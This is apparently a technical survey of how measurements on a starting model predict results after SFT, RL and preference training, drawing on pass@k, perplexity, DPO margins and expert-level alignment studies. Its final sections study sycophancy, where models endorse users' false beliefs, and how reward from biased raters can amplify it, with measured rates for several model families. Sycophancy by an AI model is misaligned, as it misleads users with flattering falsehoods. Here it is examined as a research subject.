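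Estimating p is also harder for a real model. In the puzzle, a computer could calculate the probability of switching to the hammer directly, even when it was one in 100,000, but a developer usually has to estimate p from samples. Suppose the planned run has 6,400 groups of 16, and the true expected number of successful groups is 35. A trial with a tenth as many attempts would find only three or four successes. A typical sampling error in that count would put the predicted chance of taking off anywhere from about 20% to 70%. The trial would still help identify runs that are almost certain to work or to fail.

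Nobody has yet tested the threshold on a model with ordinary pretraining. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried the puzzle on four versions of OLMo 3 7B, from the base model to the finished one. On single decisions, post-training made the model more likely to change tools after a failure. But even the finished version won only 60% of the games in which the usual tool worked, mostly because some of its replies were not valid moves. They judged the model too unreliable for RL on the puzzle, so they could not compare the expected number of successful groups with the result of training.

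## Ranking checkpoints before they are trained further

A developer often needs to know only which of two checkpoints (saved versions of a model) will be better after the same training, not whether the training will succeed. A measure may rank the two correctly even if it predicts their final scores poorly.

### Perplexity before fine-tuning

During pretraining, developers mostly watch perplexity, the exponential of the average log-loss per token on text the model hasn't trained on. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Larger models tend to have lower perplexity and to do better after fine-tuning, so perplexity seems a reasonable way to choose between models of equal size too.

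Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested this on 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model. They pretrained each version on 100 billion more tokens, varying the training objective, the mix of sources and the filtering of the text. They then fine-tuned every version on three kinds of task. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs, they tried to predict which version would score higher after fine-tuning. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

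| Basis for the prediction | Commonsense reasoning | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on removed spans of text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score on document questions, with examples in the prompt | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Classifier combining five measures | 75% | 73% | 75% |

Choosing the model with the lower perplexity was wrong for 62 to 67% of pairs, which is worse than chance. This is probably because some of the models had been trained to restore missing spans of text, which seems to help later fine-tuning but doesn't improve ordinary next-token prediction. Perplexity might not fail so badly when all the candidates share one training objective. But *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied only settings such as weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small, and the model with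 the lowest pretraining loss still did not have the lowest loss after fine-tuning.

Even the classifier was wrong about a quarter of the time. Its accuracy was close to 50% for the fifth of pairs that ended up most alike and about 90% for the fifth that ended up furthest apart. It is therefore more useful for drawing up a shortlist than for picking the best model, which was always among the seven or eight it ranked highest.

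### Scores after SFT and results after RL

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) shows that the checkpoint with the highest score after SFT, which developers usually choose for RL, can score lower after RL than another checkpoint. Repeating the same SFT examples many times kept raising the score, but the overtrained models gained less from RL. Training on the shortest examples also raised the score quickly, because they resemble what the model already writes, but it taught the model less about hard problems. In one comparison, a Llama model trained on varied, unrepeated examples scored about 5% lower after SFT than one trained on repeated examples, but about 6% higher after RL.

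An average score also doesn't show how a model's successes are spread over the problems. Suppose model A always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while model B solves each problem in 30% of attempts. Model A has the higher pass@1, but its pass@64 is still 50%, while model B's is almost 100%. GRPO can improve only model B, because only its groups of attempts contain both successes and failures.

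Kang and colleagues therefore tried two predictors: pass@64 and held-out loss, which is the log-loss on SFT examples kept out of training. They trained hundreds of models on mathematics, using more than a million GPU hours, but each correlation below comes from only 10 to 17 SFT models. A rank correlation of 1 means that the predicted order of the models exactly matches the order of their final scores.

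| What varied during SFT | Starting model | SFT models | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and repetitions | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 16 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and repetitions | Mistral NeMo 12B Instruct | 10 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 17 | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B Instruct | 12 | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

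Held-out loss has no entry in the last two rows because models trained on different datasets share no held-out examples. The correlations in those rows are averages over three groups of models with similar training budgets, and each group has only about four Mistral models. Predicting the final score was harder than ranking the models. For the ten Mistral models, R² was 0.29 with pass@1, 0.57 with pass@64 and 0.79 with held-out loss, all with wide error margins.

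Both starting models in the table had already been post-trained. The only true base model in the study, Qwen3-4B, behaved differently. SFT raised its score substantially, but after RL most of the SFT versions scored no higher than the base model did, and some scored lower. Kang and colleagues left Qwen3-4B out of the correlations.

Later papers found the same reversal. In *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026), the training method with the lowest score before RL (27.5) had the highest score after it (61.1). *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports that RL collapsed when it started from a 30B model's sixteenth pass over the SFT data but succeeded from the eighth, even though the later checkpoint had a higher pass@1. In a coding experiment, *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) found that the highest-scoring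 SFT checkpoint was the worst starting point for RL in every repetition. In that experiment, the best pass@10 reached during RL had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the entropy (variety) of the model's next-token predictions and −0.75 with pass@1.

Held-out loss has a more limited use. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) fine-tuned agents by SFT alone, and choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss would have lowered task success by 2.1 to 6.7 points. The loss began to rise after the first pass over the data, while success kept improving until at least the third. So a rising loss may be a warning about later RL even while the model is still improving at the task.

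Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for true base models in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a 1B model and ran RL directly on checkpoints saved along the way. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k after it. But a 4B model, which started with higher scores on competition problems, gained no more from RL than the 1B model did. Adding mathematical text to the 1B model's pretraining increased its gain from RL.

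Final scores are easier to predict than gains, since a model that starts out strong usually ends up strong. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, compared how predictable the two were on individual competition problems that a starting model solved in less than about 10% of attempts. The study used 18 trained versions of two 1.5B models, one a base model specialised in mathematics and the other already trained on long reasoning. Largely the same problems improved across independent runs from the same starting model, despite different algorithms and data. The measures available before training, including the success rate and the probability of a correct solution, accounted for 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final accuracy for the two models, but only 30% and 24% of that in gains.

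This is some evidence that how hard a problem is to learn depends more on the starting model than on the training recipe, and that current measures miss most of this difficulty. Difficulty isn't a property of the problem alone, because the two starting models' gains on the same problems had a correlation of only 0.25. The best predictor of a new run's gains was the gains of one other trained version of the same model. The average correlations were 0.52 and 0.34, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for all the earlier measures combined. But nobody has such a version when training a new base model for the first time.

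### Habits and component skills

Base models with similar scores can respond very differently to RL. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores, but after identical training Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

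Before training, Qwen checked its results, abandoned failing approaches, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. To test whether these habits mattered, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on worked examples that displayed them. RL then brought Llama up to Qwen's level, even when every example ended in a wrong answer. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left it at 30 to 35%. Llama also caught up after further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in these habits, but not after the same amount of text with few of them.

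The interventions are good evidence that the habits caused the improvement on Countdown. A developer can count such habits without knowing any correct answers, but needs to know which ones matter. In this game, RL strengthened checking and backtracking and often suppressed the other two.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes a more general test with two measurements. Whole-solution support is the chance of sampling at least one complete solution within a feasible number of attempts, in other words pass@k at the largest affordable k. Component-skill coverage is the success rate on the weakest step of a solution when the model receives the correct intermediate state and an instruction for what to do next. Together they suggest what to do before RL:

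- **Amplification:** both are high, so RL can make existing solutions more frequent.
- **Composition-limited:** the model can do every step but almost never completes the whole. It may need examples of combined steps, or rewards for partial progress.
- **Acquisition-limited:** both are low, so the model probably needs to learn the missing skills first.

If a model solves whole problems but fails the component tests, the tests may be faulty, or the model may be using another method, a shortcut or a memorized answer.

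In Qu's protocol, the developer takes verified solutions written by people, programs or a stronger model and splits them into steps. The developer then measures both quantities and sets the thresholds for "high" and "low" before seeing any training results. In a further test, the developer gives the model the first few steps of a solution and asks it to finish. If its success rate jumps, the likely obstacle is combining the steps.

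Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. For example, F turns 58213 into 82135, and G then turns that into 12135. Each problem combined two to four operations. Qu gave three small models different SFT histories, then trained them all with the same RL, using a pass/fail reward. The last three columns give pass@1 before and after RL.

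| SFT before RL | F / G alone | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 100% / 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 95–100% / 0–1% | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 100% / 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 100% / 100% | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |

Two of the three models that had mastered both operations learned nothing from RL, because they never produced a complete solution to reinforce. Before RL, the third model, Gemma, also solved none of the test problems in 9,600 samples, but it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. A developer should therefore measure whether a model can produce complete solutions to the problems that RL will use.

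The component test was also misleading in the second row, where the models failed G on its own but sometimes used it correctly within a complete solution. Qu acknowledges that measuring component skills hasn't yet been shown to improve on predictions from whole solutions alone, but these skills do seem to affect how much help a model needs. A hundred combined examples were enough for models that knew both operations to produce complete solutions, but not for models that knew only F.

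### Whether RL only amplifies

If RL can only make existing solutions more frequent, the base model's pass@k at large k is a ceiling on what RL can achieve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current methods have this limit. RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but their starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one maths test, a 32B base model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version. The base models could solve nearly every problem that the RL-trained models could. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain these results, since a manual check of 25 very hard problems that a base model had solved found valid reasoning for 24. The maths experiments used true base models, while those on coding and images started from post-trained ones.

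Even if the ceiling is real, it poorly predicts performance after RL. With six RL algorithms, pass@1 after training was still more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256. The ceiling also doesn't apply to SFT on a stronger model's solutions, which raised success rates above the base model's at every number of attempts tested.

Bansal and colleagues reply that the narrowing comes from doing SFT first. In their experiments on school maths problems, applying RL directly to pretraining checkpoints raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while applying it after SFT raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. However, Yue and colleagues often saw base models overtake RL-trained ones only after more than 32 attempts, so the two results may be compatible. In Qu's experiment, RL raised Gemma's pass@64 on the test problems from zero to 50%, but this doesn't settle the question either, because training had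 a few rare successes to build on.

The latest evidence mostly favours Yue and colleagues. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three tests of tool use. In 36 of the 42 comparisons, the base models gained more from extra attempts, up to 128, than their post-trained versions did. On a simulated shopping site, Gemma 4 31B completed over 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 56% for its post-trained version. A base model's occasional success on a task therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained model can do it. However, the base models had a more forgiving interface for calling tools, and the comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't isolate the effect of RL.

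For prediction, the dispute matters less than it seems, because under either view RL with a pass/fail reward needs some successes to start from.

### From correct answers to honesty

All these experiments measured success on tasks with a known correct result. Pass@k would be the wrong measure for a target such as honesty, because it requires only one success in k attempts and a developer wants every reply to be honest. If a model corrects the user's mistake about antibiotics and flu in 90% of its replies, at least one of 64 replies will almost certainly do so. Most models would probably score close to 100%, which would make ranking them impossible. The chance that all 64 replies correct the mistake is only 0.1% for this model, and 53% for a model that corrects it in 99% of replies. Oh and colleagues use the chance that all k attempts succeed to assess how consistent agents are.

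The check would also have to change. A program can compare a maths answer with the correct one, but honesty depends on whether the model tells the user what it has reason to think is true. A human or automated judge can miss a plausible falsehood, and taking more samples gives the model more chances to produce one. The developer would need to know how often the judge is wrong and how often the model gives dishonest replies that would earn a high reward.

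Qu's component tests might carry over more easily. A developer could test separately whether the model can identify flu as viral, whether it detects the false assumption in the user's question, and whether it will contradict a user who sounds confident. If the model passes the first two tests and fails the third, more medical text in pretraining is unlikely to help. Researchers would have to compare the test results with the models' honesty after further training, including under pressure from users, to find out whether such tests can rank checkpoints.

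## Distance measured on preference pairs and on individual experts

Developers usually express targets such as honesty as preference pairs, and they can measure the starting model's margin on a pair before training. The margin is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus the log-probability of the rejected one. If it is far below zero, the model seems to be far from the intended behaviour.

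### Answers of different lengths

Suppose the preferred reply to the question about antibiotics and flu is a 40-token correction, and the rejected reply is "Take them for seven days", which is 8 tokens. The model's log-loss is 1.5 nats per token on the correction and 2.5 on the rejected reply. The log probabilities are therefore −60 and −20, so the margin is −40 nats and the rejected reply is e^40 times likelier. Per token, however, the correction is ahead by 1 nat. A model that looks very far from the target on the total margin is therefore already on the right side of it once the log probabilities are divided by length.

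The choice between total and per-token probability matters in practice because people usually prefer the longer answer, and longer answers tend to have lower total probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) tested four post-trained chat models on a public set of preference pairs. The models gave the preferred answer the higher total probability in only 40 to 42% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing, but gave it the higher probability per token in 53 to 54%.

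Dividing by length has a drawback, because models don't generate text from per-token averages, and Chen and colleagues point out that it is unclear how anyone could sample that way. But the total, as with example answers, covers only one wording of the correction. A developer could avoid most of the problem by writing two replies of equal length that differ only on whether antibiotics work. Another option is to correct for length during training, as *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) does with a length-normalized version of DPO, which earlier work found to reduce the bias towards long answers.

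The total margin does help to predict what ordinary DPO will achieve. If m is the amount by which a pair's margin has grown since training began, and β is the tilt strength, the DPO loss on that pair is

loss = log(1 + exp(−m/β)).

Every pair therefore starts with a loss of log 2, or 0.69, whatever its margin. To make the correction more likely than the short reply, training has to add 40 nats to the margin. With β = 10, that means reducing the loss to 0.018. For a pair that starts at −5 nats, the loss only has to fall to 0.47.

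Chen and colleagues derived this condition and then trained several models on pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. In a run with a 2.8B Pythia model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time the validation loss was lowest, and had mostly widened margins that were already positive. Correct rankings also don't guarantee good answers, since as training moved the model further from its starting point, it ranked more pairs correctly while judges liked the answers it generated less.

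### Which pairs a model learns first

All pairs start with the same DPO loss, so the loss can't show in advance which ones will be hard. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) instead trained four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, each on ten different subsets of the data, and tracked 300 held-out pairs. For each pair, they recorded the step after which the margin's growth stayed above a fixed threshold. The models learned the pairs in a very similar order across all 40 combinations of model and subset.

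Recording this step for every pair takes a lot of computation, so they looked for a substitute. They trained a model on half the data and computed its DPO loss on each pair in the other half. For each of the four models, the rank correlation between this validation loss and the learning step, both averaged over runs, was between 0.92 and 0.93. Simpler measures did much worse. Hard pairs tended to have longer answers and less favourable reward scores, but the ranges for easy and hard pairs overlapped heavily.

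The substitute still needs a lot of training. To score a whole dataset, Gao and colleagues split it in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other, then repeated this with two more random splits. Training these six models on half the data each is equivalent to three full training runs before the real one begins. This takes only about eight GPU hours for a 7B model, but the scores come from trained models, so they don't measure an untrained one. A 3B model can score pairs for a 7B model, though this worked slightly less well than using the 7B model itself.

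In experiments with four models that had already been through SFT, including the hardest pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% on one dataset. Larger models could use more of the hard pairs. On another dataset, the best share of pairs to keep, counting from the easiest, was 64% for a 3B model and 81% for a 14B model. Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs exceed a model's capacity.

Wrong labels are another possible explanation. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help, but it could only have helped if most of those labels were wrong. Using a reward model to find and reverse the wrong ones raised a Mistral model's win rate only from 15.1% to 15.4%, while dropping the harder half of the pairs raised it to 27.1%. So label errors probably aren't the main cause, although two of the three hardest examples printed in the paper were mislabelled. Dropping the hard pairs also left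 the same Mistral model with a lower score on school maths problems, 14.5% compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO, partly because the removed pairs included many maths problems and partly because the model ignored the required answer format.

### Whether a large gap makes a pair useful

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that the most useful pairs are those with the largest gap. Their measure requires a reward model but no trial training:

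alignment potential = size of the reward margin − size of the model's own margin.

The reward margin is the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers. The model's own margin is calculated per token and multiplied by a scaling factor that the developer has to tune. Huang and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models on the 40% of pairs with the highest potential. On two benchmarks, this gave win rates 2.5 to 7.1 points higher than training on a random 40%.

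The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the formula ignores which answer the language model favours. In one example, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2 and the language model favoured the correct one by 5.5. If the formula counted direction, the gap would be 11.7, nearly seven times the average. Instead it gives 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, so the pair is left out. The formula therefore selects pairs on which the reward model has a clear preference and the language model is undecided, and avoids pairs on which the two strongly disagree.

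That is sensible when the reward model is wrong, but the formula gives the same 0.7 when the language model is wrong, so it can be useful for choosing training data and still measure distance poorly. For example, if the language model strongly favours telling the user to take antibiotics for seven days, and the reward model strongly favours the correction, the pair has little alignment potential even though the language model is far from the target.

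*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, February 2026) disputes the advice to discard hard pairs, arguing that they are useful with a different training method. DPO depends only on the margin between two answers, so it can widen that margin while making both answers less likely, and the researchers suspect that this happens more when the answers are similar. They used DPO on the easier pairs, then SFT on the preferred answers from the rest. For a Llama 3 8B model that had already been through SFT, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on one benchmark from 9.4% with DPO alone to 14.4%, but lowered the win rate on another from 20.4% to 16.6%.

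The method also helped only when it was applied to a small share of the pairs. The best result came from treating about a tenth of the dataset as difficult. When half was treated as difficult, the length-adjusted win rate fell to 3.8%, about the same as before preference training.

Pang and colleagues also use "difficult" differently. They call a pair difficult if a language model gave its two answers similar ratings, regardless of which model is being trained. Gao and colleagues had found that differences in ratings were a poor guide to which pairs a model learns late. The reply is therefore evidence that pairs with similar ratings include useful examples, but it doesn't refute the finding about pairs that models struggle to learn.

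### How far apart the model places good and bad answers

A developer can also compare the starting model's internal states on preferred and rejected texts. An internal state is the long list of numbers that a model computes when it reads a text and uses to predict the next token. If preferred and rejected texts produce very different states, the model already represents the distinction that training is meant to teach it to use.

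Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, tested this on the base model Llama-2-7B. They showed it statements and asked whether it would say them. To display agreeableness, for example, it had to answer "Yes" to a statement about treating people with kindness and "No" to one about enjoying confrontations. Each behaviour had 500 "Yes" statements and 500 "No" statements. Before training, they measured the distance between the model's average internal state for the "Yes" statements and its average for the "No" statements, which they call preference distinguishability.

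When DPO trains only the model's last layer, all examples start with the same loss, so they have equal weight in the first update, which is proportional to the difference between the two averages. Im and Li proved that after t steps, the weights have moved by at most a constant times t times the distance between the averages. When they tested five behaviours, the loss fell fastest for the most distinguishable and slowest for the least. The pattern was similar when they trained all the model's weights, and again with a Mistral model.

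Training on several behaviours at once widens the gap in progress between them. Suppose the difference vectors for two behaviours are perpendicular and have lengths 4 and 1. The first update follows their average and improves the more distinguishable behaviour 16 times as much as the other. A behaviour that matters greatly to the developer may therefore improve slowly because the model barely separates its good and bad examples.

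Distinguishability can predict how fast a model learns a behaviour, but it doesn't measure how far the model is from the target. DPO pushed the two groups of statements further apart. When Im and Li reversed all the labels and trained again, the DPO-trained models learned the unwanted behaviour faster than the base model. A large separation makes a distinction easy to learn in either direction, so it doesn't indicate whether a model already behaves well.

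The separation also depends heavily on the data. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell preferred from rejected answers using a small Qwen model's internal states. Preference training made the answers somewhat easier to tell apart, but the choice of dataset made a much larger difference. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) added wrong labels and found that a behaviour with well-separated examples stayed learnable at higher label error rates.

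Ordinary conversations are harder to separate than "Yes" and "No" statements. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, found that a simple linear classifier picked the reply people preferred in about 61% of pairs. An earlier version of the paper had reported 84.5%. A more flexible classifier reached about 65% on HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences. An estimated 25 to 30% of that dataset's labels are noise, so even a perfect judge might agree with only 70 to 75% of them.

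### Nine experts, nine starting gaps

Preference datasets usually combine the judgments of many people. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, May 2026) treated each person as a separate target, which lets researchers compare one model's starting gaps across people. The study used scores that nine experts, three from language-processing research and six from the IT industry, had given to business proposals generated from patents. The experts scored qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness.

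The researchers tried to make Llama-3.1-8B, which they describe as their base model, give the same scores as each expert. They began with a plain prompt (zero-shot), then added a few of the expert's scores as examples (few-shot). They also fine-tuned a copy of the model on each expert's scores. Finally, they used AlphaEdit, which makes small, targeted changes to the model's weights. The table gives the percentage of scores that matched the expert's exactly.

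| Expert | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8 | 41.8 | 34.2 | 33.8 |
| B | 23.2 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 31.9 |
| C | 2.3 | 10.9 | 29.1 | 23.3 |
| D | 9.4 | 30.4 | 45.9 | 20.3 |
| E | 17.5 | 22.8 | 21.5 | 22.8 |
| F | 15.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 28.2 |
| G | 15.0 | 19.1 | 31.0 | 31.7 |
| H | 14.4 | 30.3 | 32.8 | 34.4 |
| I | 14.3 | 22.5 | 33.7 | 38.6 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that alignment is harder when an expert's scoring is further from the model's initial behaviour. If so, experts with low zero-shot accuracy should also have low accuracy after training. The paper doesn't report that correlation, but we can calculate it from the table:

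| Zero-shot accuracy compared with | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot accuracy | 0.80 | 0.28 to 0.96 |
| Accuracy after editing | 0.48 | −0.28 to 0.87 |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.61 to 0.71 |

The starting gap barely predicts the result of fine-tuning in this sample. Expert D had the second-lowest accuracy at the start and the highest after fine-tuning, while Expert E started third and finished last. Experts who started further away tended to gain more, partly because a low start leaves more room to improve.

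The correlations get weaker as the intervention changes the model more, plausibly because a prompt has to work with the model's existing habits, while fine-tuning can replace them. If this pattern holds, a starting gap is least informative about fine-tuning, whose results developers most want to predict. Few-shot accuracy may be a better guide, as its correlation with accuracy after fine-tuning is 0.60, but the interval runs from −0.11 to 0.90.

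Nine experts are far too few to establish any of this. With nine points, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to differ from zero at the usual 5% level, and only the few-shot correlation in the table does. Leaving out expert D alone would raise the fine-tuning correlation from 0.10 to 0.37. If the true correlation with editing were 0.48, a study would need about 32 experts to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The accuracies are also imprecise. Expert C's 2.3% would correspond to one match in 43, which could occur even if the true rate were 12%. The results therefore neither support nor rule out the claim that a larger gap makes fine-tuning harder.

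The starting gap looks more useful for comparing the qualities being scored than for comparing experts. Across all nine experts, editing raised accuracy on technical validity from 18.2% to 44.5% at best, but accuracy on innovativeness rose only from 1.2% to 6.6%. Across the six qualities, the correlation between starting and best accuracy is 0.85, though this is based on even fewer data points than the comparison of nine experts. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model can judge technical validity mostly from the proposal itself, whereas innovativeness depends on outside knowledge and personal values.

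### When raters disagree or change their minds

All these calculations treat an expert's scores as fixed. About three months after the first round, Lin and colleagues asked experts to score some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one. The paper doesn't give the number of repeated scores, and these percentages could come from as few as eight. Taken at face value, though, they mean the fine-tuned models for experts B and D matched the original scores more often than experts matched their own.

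Every score the experts repeated was within one point of their original, so they were perfectly consistent if scores one point apart count as a match. By that standard, the edited models agreed with the experts only 58.5% of the time, up from 45.7% with the plain prompt. The experts' inconsistency therefore explains some of the disagreement under exact matching, but much of it was a real difference between model and expert.

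When the researchers added each expert's written scoring criteria to the information used for editing, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, so the criteria didn't provide a better target. The experts had written them after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalizing. They may also rely on judgments they can't put into words.

Disagreement between people causes a similar problem for preference pairs. If a share a of raters prefers one answer, and their choices follow the standard statistical model of preferences, Chen and colleagues show that perfect DPO training would give

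final margin = starting margin + β × log(a/(1 − a)).

With β = 10, the margin should grow by 46 nats on a pair where 99% of raters agree, but by only 2 where 55% agree. It shouldn't change where raters are evenly split. The correction that started 40 nats behind would overtake the short reply only if more than 98% of raters preferred it. But most datasets record only one person's choice or the majority's, so a developer can't tell how far the margin should move.

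Averaging doesn't always produce a usable target either. If one expert gives a proposal 2 points and another gives it 5, a model that answers 3 or 4 agrees with neither. Lin and colleagues suggest representing the whole range of expert views instead. A developer could then measure how far the model's distribution of answers is from the experts'. This is reasonable for the market potential of a business idea, where informed people can differ. It would be a mistake for the question about antibiotics, because raters may share a bias towards replies that agree with the user. A model that repeated the false claim as often as those raters preferred it would appear to have no gap.

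## Predicting sycophancy from the base model's own answers

If raters prefer replies that agree with the user, training on their judgments can make a model more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues derived a formula that predicts whether this will happen, using only a reward model and answers from the starting model.

### The covariance theorem

The formula applies to prompts that convey a false belief. A user may state the belief ("I think antibiotics cure the flu") or build it into a question, like the earlier one about how many days to take them. Each answer gets a score A of 1 if it endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. A model's sycophancy is its average A on these prompts. By this definition, bad advice about flu counts as ignorance rather than sycophancy when the user hasn't suggested a false belief.

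The theorem covers any behaviour that one can score, so let g be the score, for example A. Recall that ideal training with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of an answer with reward r by exp(βr)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's answers. The average of g after training is therefore

average of (g × exp(βr)) / Z,

where the average is again over the starting model's answers. Subtracting the average of g before training gives

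change in g = [average of (g × exp(βr)) − (average of g) × Z] / Z.

The bracket is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the definition of a covariance. So

change in g = covariance of g and exp(βr) / Z.

This is Theorem 1. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it goes together with a high exp(βr) in the starting model's answers.

For a yes/no behaviour such as agreeing, let p be the starting model's rate of agreement. Let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) over its agreeing answers and m₀ the average over the rest, which we can call correcting answers. Then Z = p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀, and the theorem becomes

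change in p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Suppose the model agrees 30% of the time before training, m₁ is 1.5 and m₀ is 1.0. Then Z is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 1.15, and the change is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 / 1.15 = 0.091, so agreement rises to about 39%. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, from 3:7 to 4.5:7.

The result describes an ideal optimum. A real RL run may stop before reaching it, and a network can't adjust its answers to one prompt without affecting others. For best-of-n sampling, Shapira and colleagues prove a similar but exact formula. It replaces exp(βr)/Z with n times the (n−1)th power of the answer's reward rank.

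### Weak and strong optimization

When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the formula simplifies to

change in p ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of correcting answers).

The difference in brackets is the reward gap. A developer who only wants to know the direction of a small change can score some answers of each kind and compare the two averages.

The factor p(1 − p) makes the change small if the model almost never agrees before training. Suppose every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting answer, so that training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^β. At β = 1, a model that starts at 30% agreement rises to 54%, but one that starts at 0.1% rises only to 0.27%. Strong optimization can still make a model with a low starting rate agree often. At β = 7, the second model agrees 52% of the time.

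Strong optimization can also reverse the direction of the change, because exp(βr) gives more and more weight to the highest rewards. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while one correcting answer in a hundred scores 5 and the rest score 0. The mean rewards are 1 and 0.05, so the reward gap favours agreement. For a model that starts by agreeing 30% of the time, the full formula gives:

| Tilt strength β | Agreement after training |
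|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 1.4% |

At β = 2, the rare excellent corrections dominate. The opposite can happen when the reward gap favours correction but a few agreeing answers score very high. A developer may easily miss such rare answers. In this example, a sample of 64 correcting answers has a 53% chance of containing none that scores 5.

### How often models agree before preference training

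The prediction depends on p, and researchers have disagreed about how large p is before preference training. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that Anthropic's large pretrained models already tended to take the user's side on questions of politics, philosophy and language research. According to Yao and colleagues, RL from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, a researcher writing as nostalgebraist ran one of the tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy, while only some later, instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

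Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, used the same tests on Google's PaLM models and found that larger models were more sycophantic. Instruction tuning, a form of SFT that involves no preference pairs, made the 8-billion-parameter model repeat the user's opinion 26% more often. The tuned models endorsed the claim that 1 + 1 = 956446 if the user did, although all but the smallest almost always rejected such claims when the user gave no opinion.

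Yao and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the choice of test. Perez and Wei measured agreement with an opinion in the prompt, whereas others measured how often a model drops its answer when the user objects. Yao and colleagues rarely saw base models do this.

Yang and colleagues compare the stages most directly. The table gives the sycophancy rates, in percent, for their three tests and three model families.

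| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Flattering or evasive advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
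| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

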